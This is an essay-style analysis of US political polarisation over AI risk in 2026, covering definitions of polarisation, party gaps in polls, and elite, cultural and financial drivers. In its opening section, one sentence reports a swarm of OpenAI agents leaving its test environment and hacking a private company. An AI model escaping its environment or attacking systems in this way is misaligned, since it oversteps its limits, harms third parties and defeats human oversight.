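# Political polarisation over AI risk, compared with earlier technologies, and the role of social media

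## What it means for a risk to be polarised

Polarisation over AI risk is division within a society over how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what governments should do about it. It became a prominent subject in the United States in 2026, when companies building the most capable AI systems publicly warned that humans might lose control of them. Most of the relevant surveys and bills are American, and countries with several large parties, or with less hostility between parties, may not follow the same pattern.

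The US debate over AI risk in mid-September 2026 is an example. A former researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had warned on social media that AI development could lead to human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a letter calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks, and Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisan paralysis. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China. The Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a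 philanthropic movement whose members did much to bring extinction risk to public attention.

Some politicians heard a report about an unsafe technology, while others heard an opposing camp's slogan. These two groups do not match the two parties, since Thune is a Republican. Whether such a risk counts as polarised depends on the risk and on which of several different meanings of the word is used.

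### What "AI risk" covers

The phrase "AI risk" covers at least four worries. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, as when a swarm of OpenAI's agents left its test environment in July 2026 and hacked a private company. The second is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by developing biological weapons. The third is job loss. The fourth is about data centres, the buildings that house the computers, and mostly concerns electricity bills, noise and the local environment.

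Someone can hold any one of these without the others. A voter may oppose a nearby data centre and think talk of extinction silly, while a national security official may fear engineered viruses and want data centres built faster. Some remedies also conflict more than others with people's existing political commitments. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* notes that protecting workers from automation raises awkward questions for any Republican, whereas limiting children's access to chatbots does not. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters in ten states backed restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 data-centre questions with complete counts. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that tally but cautions that it is much harder to tell how far concerns about unemployment or loss of control affected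 votes.

Politicians can tie the four worries together. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* describes posts in which Trump likened fear of AI to the "Global Warming Scam", accused Democrats of spreading it, and attributed concern about data centres to the same campaign. A follower who accepts these claims together has a view on each issue, including those he has never thought about.

### Four conditions that share a name

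**Issue polarisation** means that opinions on a question lie far apart, with few people in the middle. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, split this into two measurable parts. Dispersion is how far apart the answers are. They measure it by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. Bimodality is how far people cluster into two camps with few people between them. They measure it by kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve and approaches −2 as a population divides into two equal clusters. They use "polarisation" to refer to how much people disagree, not how they express it, so rude exchanges do not count as evidence of it.

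In *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) distinguish nine senses of polarisation, each with its own formula. One of these, "spread", is the distance between the two most extreme people in the population, so one person with an extreme view can raise it while barely changing the dispersion of opinion in a large public.

**Partisan sorting** means that opinions line up with party membership, however far apart those opinions are. The political scientist Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, argues that Americans have sorted in this way over the past half-century. In 1980 the Democratic Party had as many conservative supporters as liberal ones. Liberals now outnumber conservatives in the party five to one, while Republicans have become more conservative. These shifts largely cancel out, so the national shares of liberals, moderates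 and conservatives have hardly changed.

**Affective polarisation** is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues describe Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded and avoid socialising across party lines. In the formal model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), average animosity always rises when voters move away from the boundary between two parties, but it can also rise through shifts in opinion that do not amount to polarisation. With AI, this animosity may lead a voter to reject a warning because of who gave it. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of likely voters, the parties differed by 7 points on putting safety first and by 36 points on approving of Trump's AI policy.

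A question is **politicised** when it is openly contested in politics, whether or not the parties take opposite sides. Data centres are a clear example. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report that draws on Politico. The ballot results were nonetheless lopsided, so an issue can decide elections even when most voters agree on it.

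### Two countries on a seven-point scale

Suppose a pollster asks people in two countries, each with two parties of equal size, to rate the danger of AI from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme).

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the first party | half 1, half 7 | all 3 |
| Answers in the second party | half 1, half 7 | all 4 |
| Gap between party averages | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation, whole country | 3 | 0.5 |
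| Kurtosis, whole country | −2 | −2 |
| Does party predict a person's answer? | not at all | perfectly |

In country A the average answer is 4 and every citizen is 3 points away from it, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3, the largest this scale allows. In country B the average is 3.5 and every citizen is half a point away from it. The two countries have the same kurtosis because each splits into two equal clusters, which is why DiMaggio and his co-authors insist on measuring the distance between opinions as well as the shape of their distribution.

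A newspaper that looked only at party averages would report that the parties in country A agree about AI, even though no citizen holds the average view and the two halves of the country are at opposite ends of the scale. It would report that the parties in country B are split, although their members are only one step apart. If the pollster counted every answer of 4 or more as "concerned", the split in country B would look even larger, with 0% of one party concerned and 100% of the other.

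A little algebra shows how much a party gap can establish. With two parties of equal size,

total variance = average variance inside the parties + (gap ÷ 2)²

This gives 9 = 9 + 0 for country A and 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 for country B. The standard deviation can therefore never be less than half the gap between the averages. A gap of 6 points would guarantee a standard deviation of at least 3, enough to show that opinion is widely spread, but a gap of 1 guarantees only 0.5, and a gap of 0 is compatible with any standard deviation. Percentage gaps, which published polls usually report, are even weaker evidence, since the hundred-point gap in country B still guarantees a standard deviation of only 0.5.

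The example also shows how sorting can happen without anyone changing their mind. If everyone in country A who answers 1 joins one party and everyone who answers 7 joins the other, the gap between the parties rises from 0 to 6 while the standard deviation stays at 3. A pollster who tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that opinion had suddenly polarised.

This kind of misreading does occur. In *Americans have not become more politically polarized*, Fiorina (2014) argued that the title of a Pew Research Center report, "Political Polarization in the American Public", mischaracterised the report, and that calls from political journalists showed how widely people had misunderstood the findings.

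Some scholars give less weight to the distinction between sorting and polarisation. *America's Polarized Public* (2013), Alan Abramowitz's reply to Fiorina in The American Interest, treats them as two sides of one phenomenon and argues that it extends beyond activists to the large majority of the public. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025), which estimates polarisation in 92 countries, defines it as a property of relations between groups. By that definition, country A is unpolarised if the groups are the parties. Fiorina objects that such definitions would also class the United States as unpolarised in 1860, on the eve of civil war, because that year's election did not set one party against the other.

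Abramowitz is probably right that sorting changes politics a good deal even when opinions don't change. It is still worth distinguishing sorting from polarisation, because the two countries face different problems. If party leaders allowed it, a law set at 3.5 would require almost no compromise from anyone in country B. In country A, no law could come close to satisfying both halves, whichever party wrote it. DiMaggio and his co-authors expect conflict between groups only when the groups differ substantially and each is fairly united internally, and neither country meets both conditions.

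### Leaders and voters

Each of these conditions can hold among politicians without holding among the public. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of polarisation: distance between parties' positions, distance between their voters' positions, hostility among politicians, and hostility among ordinary partisans. Researchers usually study positions among leaders and hostility among voters, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one kind for evidence of another.

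In 1995 the retired senator Warren Rudman took a bitterly partisan Congress as a reflection of the country, an inference that DiMaggio and his co-authors call natural but potentially misleading. Survey evidence mostly supports their caution. Fiorina finds that elected officials, donors and activists are very well sorted by party, strong partisans less so, and weak partisans least. About a quarter of Republicans say abortion should always be a matter of personal choice, a position few Republican candidates could take.

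So far, even the leaders do not fit that pattern on AI. After Trump dismissed the risks, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took them seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats were generally more willing to regulate, but that lawmakers within both parties were "all over the map". A president's view matters far more than a backbencher's, but it is not the same as his party's view, and we can't infer what the party's voters think from either.

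### Two hard cases

Both parties can fear a danger and still not legislate on it. Most voters wanted new federal rules on AI in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In September, Solender (2026) had reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a joint bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) described wider negotiations as stuck in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In early December, the Associated Press still expected an uphill battle in the next Congress, even though Democrats had won both chambers (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

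The missing law does not prove polarisation, because several other things could explain it. Trump opposed regulation, and it was unclear whether the Republican Speaker of the House would let a bill reach the floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that even among the victorious Democrats, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Under the four definitions, the danger itself would count as politicised, with little issue polarisation and little sorting.

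The public may be more polarised over how to respond to AI risk than over the risk itself. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while respondents split over slowing down at the risk of falling behind other countries. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* shows that if voters hold similar views on one issue and divergent views on another, the electorate becomes more polarised when the divisive issue gains prominence, even if nobody's opinion on either changes. The AI debate could therefore become polarised if its focus shifted from whether AI is dangerous to competition with China.

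The other hard case is an issue that splits each party internally, as in country A, so that opinion is polarised but the parties are not sorted. Fiorina's examples are civil rights from the late 1950s and the Vietnam War a decade later. Democrats included both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of civil rights, and later both antiwar protesters and the construction workers who beat them up.

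It is debatable whether disagreement is safer when it is unsorted. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats sorting as a risk factor for destructive conflict, because it makes opponents easy to stereotype and leaves fewer people who might persuade their own side by unexpectedly agreeing with the other. Fiorina points out that the unsorted quarrels over race and Vietnam led to violence far more often than today's politics does. Both views can be right, since sorting may make a dispute harder to end without causing the violence.

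AI has produced some of the cross-party alliances expected of an unsorted issue, such as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders working with the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna. It has also divided Republicans. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, cleared a state House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the Trump White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Still, a party can be divided without looking like country A. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes religious and populist sceptics at one end and technology enthusiasts at the other, but places the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a loose, business-friendly group between them, with weak convictions on AI and some willingness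 to be persuaded.

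## How divided the public is over AI risk

Most Americans in both parties worry about AI. Republicans were more worried for several years, and Democrats have recently overtaken them, but the parties are still fairly close on how dangerous AI is. They differ more on how fast it should develop and how much the government should regulate it, and much more on which politicians would handle it best.

### The party gap since 2021

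The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, and the last column gives the difference between the parties.

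| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The parties then moved 10 points each in opposite directions, so the gap closed and reopened, and the party that had been less concerned became the more concerned one. By this measure, the gap in June 2026, the year AI became a midterm issue, was half its size in 2021, before candidates campaigned on AI. If the gap kept shifting by 6 points a year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would pass its 2021 size in 2028, although six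 readings are weak evidence for a forecast.

Most of the change came from the ideological ends of the two parties. Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. In 2023 liberal Democrats were about as concerned as Democrats in general, but by 2026 they were 7 points above their party's average. Pew found no significant change among the moderates of either party, which fits Fiorina's finding that weak partisans are the least sorted.

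These party differences account for very little of the disagreement among Americans. If "more excited" is scored as −1, "equally both" as 0 and "more concerned" as 1, the average in June 2026 was about 0.39 for Republicans and 0.47 for Democrats, and the variance across all adults was about 0.43. By the formula in the previous section, the variance due to party was (0.08 ÷ 2)², or 0.0016, which is 0.4% of the total. In 2021 the share was about 2%. The scoring is crude because it treats the three answers as evenly spaced, but party's share would still be small with a different spacing.

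Pew's question covers AI in general, and a person can be concerned about chatbots in schools without fearing a catastrophe. But polls about human survival show a similar reversal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 believed AI threatened humanity, against 60% of Biden voters (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). In the Politico poll of 13 to 15 September 2026, which grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the swing is uncertain.

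Nearly all of the difference between left and right in the Politico figures came from people who saw a "significant" risk, who made up 26% of the left and 17% of the right. On each side, 17% thought destruction almost certain.

### How far apart people's answers are

A small gap between parties can hide deep disagreement within both, as in country A of the previous section, so the full range of answers matters too. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to rate how risky AI would be for society on a five-point scale. From the lowest risk rating to the highest, the shares of respondents were 2.9%, 11.5%, 37.0%, 28.7% and 19.9%.

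With the answers numbered 1 to 5, the standard deviation is about 1.0, half the maximum possible. The kurtosis is about −0.5, much closer to the value for a bell curve than to the value for two equal camps. The answers have a single peak, at "somewhat risky", and lean from there towards greater worry. So on this question Americans show little issue polarisation.

Answers also differed little by party. Among Democrats, 49% chose one of the two highest answers, compared with 47% of Republicans. Age made more difference, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those answers and 44% of people over 64. The agreement between the parties may partly reflect timing. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported equal concern in both parties in a Pew survey from June of that year, so the Wisconsin team may have surveyed people close to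 when the parties' levels of concern crossed.

Few people want AI to develop faster, so the public has not split into two sizeable camps. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre linked to the Associated Press, from 24 to 28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. In a Gallup survey, 9% wanted the government to put speed first even if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security. The accelerationist position, that AI should be developed as fast as possible and that restraint does more harm than good, is extreme in the sense that it is far from public opinion. Fear of extinction is not extreme in that sense, since 73% of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a threat to human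 survival. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards.

### How the wording changes the gap

In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats and Republicans disagreed on some questions about AI and agreed on others. Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly. But similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important priority for the government, as did about eight in ten adults overall. The parties also gave similar answers on protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats placed more importance on limiting environmental harm, and Republicans on competing with countries such as China.

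That contrast must come from the questions, because neither sampling error between polls nor a change in the news can explain it. Respondents can call every goal on the list important, so they don't have to choose between them. People can also agree that a goal is important while having incompatible plans for who would control AI and how. Republicans probably find it harder to say that AI is developing too quickly, because that means criticising how things are going now, under a president who has opposed slowing down.

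The gap on speed may also be new. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a difference of only 5 points. The national figure hardly moved over the year. It was 63% in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in September, according to AP-NORC. A widening party gap with a steady national total is the pattern sorting would produce, and party leaders' statements in September might have caused it. However, the three pollsters used different samples and answer options. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. The case for a real shift would be much stronger if YouGov repeated its May question and found a gap near 20 points.

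Answers to questions about trade-offs depend heavily on what each option requires people to give up. In Gallup's survey, large majorities of both parties favoured keeping rules for safety and data security even if development slowed, and the parties were 9 points apart. The Politico poll asked about a pause in development, which people on the left supported by 58% to 28% and people on the right by 44% to 40%. As Goddard notes, Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on staying ahead of other countries, and a pause threatens that lead more directly than a safety rule does. Opposing a pause is also much more common than wanting to drop the rules. About 31% of all adults in the Politico poll thought development should carry on, more than three times the share in Gallup's survey who would give up rules for speed.

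The wording of a poll question can remove a partisan gap. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for more cautious development, asked voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of each party preferred the careful approach. The question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This made it hard to reject, so the result is weak evidence that the parties agreed on anything more demanding.

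The largest gap between the parties comes from a question that barely concerns AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he has. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, against 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. Respondents could answer out of loyalty to a leader, without any opinion on AI. The same comparison produced gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, and AI regulation had the smallest gap of the eight subjects Annenberg asked about. It may be more informative that 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

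Annenberg also asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties said yes, but the 24-point gap between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) is wider than any of the gaps on how dangerous AI is. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the centre, therefore went too far when he concluded that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue".

This gap may again partly reflect party loyalty, because "the government" in early 2026 meant the Trump administration. But some of it probably predates his return to office. Gizmodo cites a Fox News poll from May 2023 in which 82% of Biden voters and 70% of Trump voters wanted federal regulation of AI. Republicans were less keen on federal rules even though they were more fearful of AI than Democrats at the time.

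Opinion differed more by people's expectations of AI than by party. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of outlook relative to party, because it uses only the two ends of the scale and just 7% of the sample was at the positive end.

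Poll results also depend on the answers people are offered. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 84% of Republicans named their own. Almost everyone chose one of the two parties, which suggests that the pollsters did not encourage any other answer. When AP-NORC let people say "neither" or "both equally", only about half of each party's supporters chose their own side, and roughly three in ten said neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Many partisans evidently prefer not to choose a party on AI, but will back their own if a pollster makes them choose.

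The table puts these questions in order of the gap they produced.

| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is highly risky for society (top two answers of five) | Eom and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May 2026) | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 9 |
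| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity* | The Blaze | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Pause AI development* | The Blaze | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

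*By 2024 presidential vote instead of party.

The surveys differ in date and method, so gaps of 7 and 9 points are not meaningfully different, but the broad order is still informative. The parties are closest on whether AI is dangerous. They differ more when asked to judge what the authorities are doing about it, and split almost completely when the question names two rival politicians.

### Whom people trust to regulate

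In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This is probably because people trust a government more when their own party runs it.

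That can't be the whole explanation, because opinions of AI companies shifted as well. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Attitudes to the technology itself changed in a similar way. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), confidence that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026, and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats. In the country as a whole it stayed at about 46%. Democrats may have come to see the companies and their products as allied with the administration, though neither survey can show that.

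This distrust could matter more in practice than the small differences over danger, because voters who agree that AI should be kept under human control may not accept the same regulator. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025. The figures for the European Union were 33% and 54%, so more Democrats trusted the EU than their own country. Majorities of both parties distrusted China's ability to regulate AI effectively.

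### Jobs and the economy

Views on job losses have shifted in much the same way as general concern. In 2024 Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026 Democrats were 7 points more likely to say so (75% to 68%). The share of Democrats who expected fewer jobs had risen by 17 points, while the share of Republicans had barely changed. The gap is wider when people are asked about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

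Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other researchers examined the beliefs behind such answers in a study for the journal Public Opinion Quarterly. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that they surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and employment, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, and found four types of belief. People at the optimistic end expected AI to help workers and make goods cheaper and better. Those at the other end expected firms to use it to replace staff and to leave consumers worse off.

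People who felt threatened by AI favoured measures to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. The optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for instance through retraining. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

That warning is plausible, and it is compatible with the evidence of broad agreement elsewhere. Latent class analysis can sort people into groups even when their opinions vary gradually, so finding four types of belief does not prove that people are far apart. Dolan gives no figures for the parties, so his account does not show whether the gap between them is close to the 7 points in Pew's question on jobs or much larger. The study does identify a likely subject for party conflict, because the choice between protecting existing jobs and retraining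 workers fits easily into older arguments about markets and regulation.

### Evidence from other countries

The American pattern may partly reflect American parties, so evidence from other countries can help show whether ideology shapes opinion elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent judged nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers work out how much each feature influences people's choices.

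People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of either of the other two features. The preference for safety held in six of the countries. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in the kind of regulation they preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before the survey that the left would favour government control more.

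They also examined who agreed that AI needs regulation. Support rose with perceived risk and showed no detectable link to ideology. This analysis was exploratory (not specified in advance), and it has a weakness as a test of political influence because it compares people of different ideologies who perceive the same level of risk. If party leaders shape how risky their followers think AI is, some of that influence would show up as an effect of risk perception. In the experiment, they compared left and right directly, which avoids that problem, and also found no difference.

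The study's measure of ideology also limits how far its findings apply to American politics. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on the left or right using three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. These questions cover economic views, and an American whose economic views are moderate can still take his opinion of AI from his party. Combining seven countries could also hide a party effect that exists in only one.

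Their figures do allow another check on issue polarisation. On the seven-point scale for whether AI needs regulation, the standard deviation was 1.59 in the United States, compared with 3 in country A, the divided country in the previous section. Across countries, it ranged from 1.00 in China to 1.97 in India. The average American answer was 5.40, well on the side of regulation.

Germany is a counterexample on ideology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend on which others, to analyse a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The model allowed political alignment to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so it cannot show that politics came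 first. The study measured alignment by how people intended to vote, which is closer to American partisanship than economic views are. Its findings and those of the seven-country survey would be consistent if people's attitudes to AI regulation followed their party more than their economic philosophy. Researchers could test this by repeating that survey and asking people which party they vote for, at least in the six countries where parties compete for power.

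## How AI risk became a party issue in the United States

Americans can take their view of AI from their party only if they know what the party's view is, and until recently neither party had a clear one. ynet recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for a decade, so that vote gave followers no party line to copy. The following March, The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in an NBC News poll trusted neither party to handle AI. According to NBC's article, reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% thought Democrats were, and 33% said neither was good. Six months later the president was calling AI risk a Democratic hoax.

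There are three main accounts of how a technical risk becomes a party issue. In the first, a party's supporters copy their leaders. In the second, people accept or dismiss a danger according to what it implies for their group's values. The third emphasises organised money, which affects what politicians dare to say. All three can operate at once, but they make different predictions about who changes their mind and when.

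### Leaders, values and money

**Elite cues** are signals by which party leaders or other trusted figures show followers what people like them think. Few voters can assess for themselves whether an AI system might escape its makers' control, so it is reasonable to rely on someone they trust. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how far people follow such cues. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could tell some respondents that he supported the liberal version of a policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever version they were told he supported. Strong Republicans and people with little political knowledge were among the most likely to move.

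The main objection is that leaders also follow voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that he announced a halt to new data-centre permits in 2026, as public opposition grew. Cues from leaders also have less influence when people can judge a matter from their own experience, such as their electricity bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, even though Trump strongly supported building them. Voters can't judge the risk of losing control of AI from their own experience, so leaders probably have more influence over opinion on that question.

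**Cultural cognition** is the tendency to judge a risk by what the judgement implies for one's group and its values. Dan Kahan and four colleagues tested it in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with more than 1,800 American adults. Nanotechnology, the engineering of very small particles and structures, suited the test because most participants knew little about it. The researchers measured how far each person favoured hierarchy over equality, and individual enterprise over collective responsibility. They then randomly assigned participants to receive almost no information or to read two short, balanced paragraphs on the technology's possible benefits and risks.

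Among people who received almost no information, values made little difference to whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who all read the same balanced paragraphs, people who favoured hierarchy and individual enterprise were more positive, and people who favoured equality and collective responsibility were more worried. Balanced information can therefore divide people even when no politician has told them what to think.

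But nanotechnology never became a significant party issue in the United States, so a disposition to divide is not enough to cause a lasting political conflict. The theory also has trouble explaining AI, because values change slowly, yet Republicans went from more worried than Democrats to less worried within two years. A defender of the theory could reply that the meaning of AI changed, from a product of liberal California to a symbol of enterprise and national strength. That is plausible, but something must have caused the change, and party leaders are the obvious candidates.

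**Organised money** can turn a risk into a party issue without persuading any voters, by changing which politicians survive and what the others are willing to say. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fairshake builds up a very large fund, punishes candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and rewards friendly candidates in both parties. There is some evidence that the threat influences politicians. According to Politico reporting cited in a September 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion column, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*, some Democratic strategists were advising the party to go easy on AI to avoid angering donors.

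One objection is that money spread across both parties should reduce the differences between them. Recipients also don't always do what donors want. In Florida the main pro-industry network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship. According to NDTV Profit, he then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

The money may have divided the parties in a way the donors did not intend. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz back that two-party network, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that their $116 million in contributions in the 2026 cycle went mainly to Republicans. This gave Democrats an opponent to campaign against. Besides the 659 advertisements about data centres, ynet counts 387 that attacked the technology giants, and puts the spending at more than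 $103 million in total, which exceeds the AI super PACs' recorded spending on the whole election.

### Trump's "hoax" posts and the Republican response

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about. The next day he published a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In another, quoted by the Hindustan Times, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". He also wrote that the people warning about AI and data centres were the same ones who had warned about climate change, and were working for others who did not have America's interests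 at heart.

The comparison lets a Republican who already believes that scientists and Democrats exaggerated climate change reach a verdict on AI without learning anything about it. But it wrongly described who was giving the warnings. The people calling for a slowdown that week included Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit, Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and his money in Texas went to Republicans.

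Trump's allies defended his position, though not all of their arguments imply that the danger is imaginary. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, repeated the word "hoax" and spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign". Many accelerationists suspect that the leading companies want rules that would lock out competitors. They could be right even if AI is dangerous, because a rule can be necessary and still benefit the companies that ask for it.

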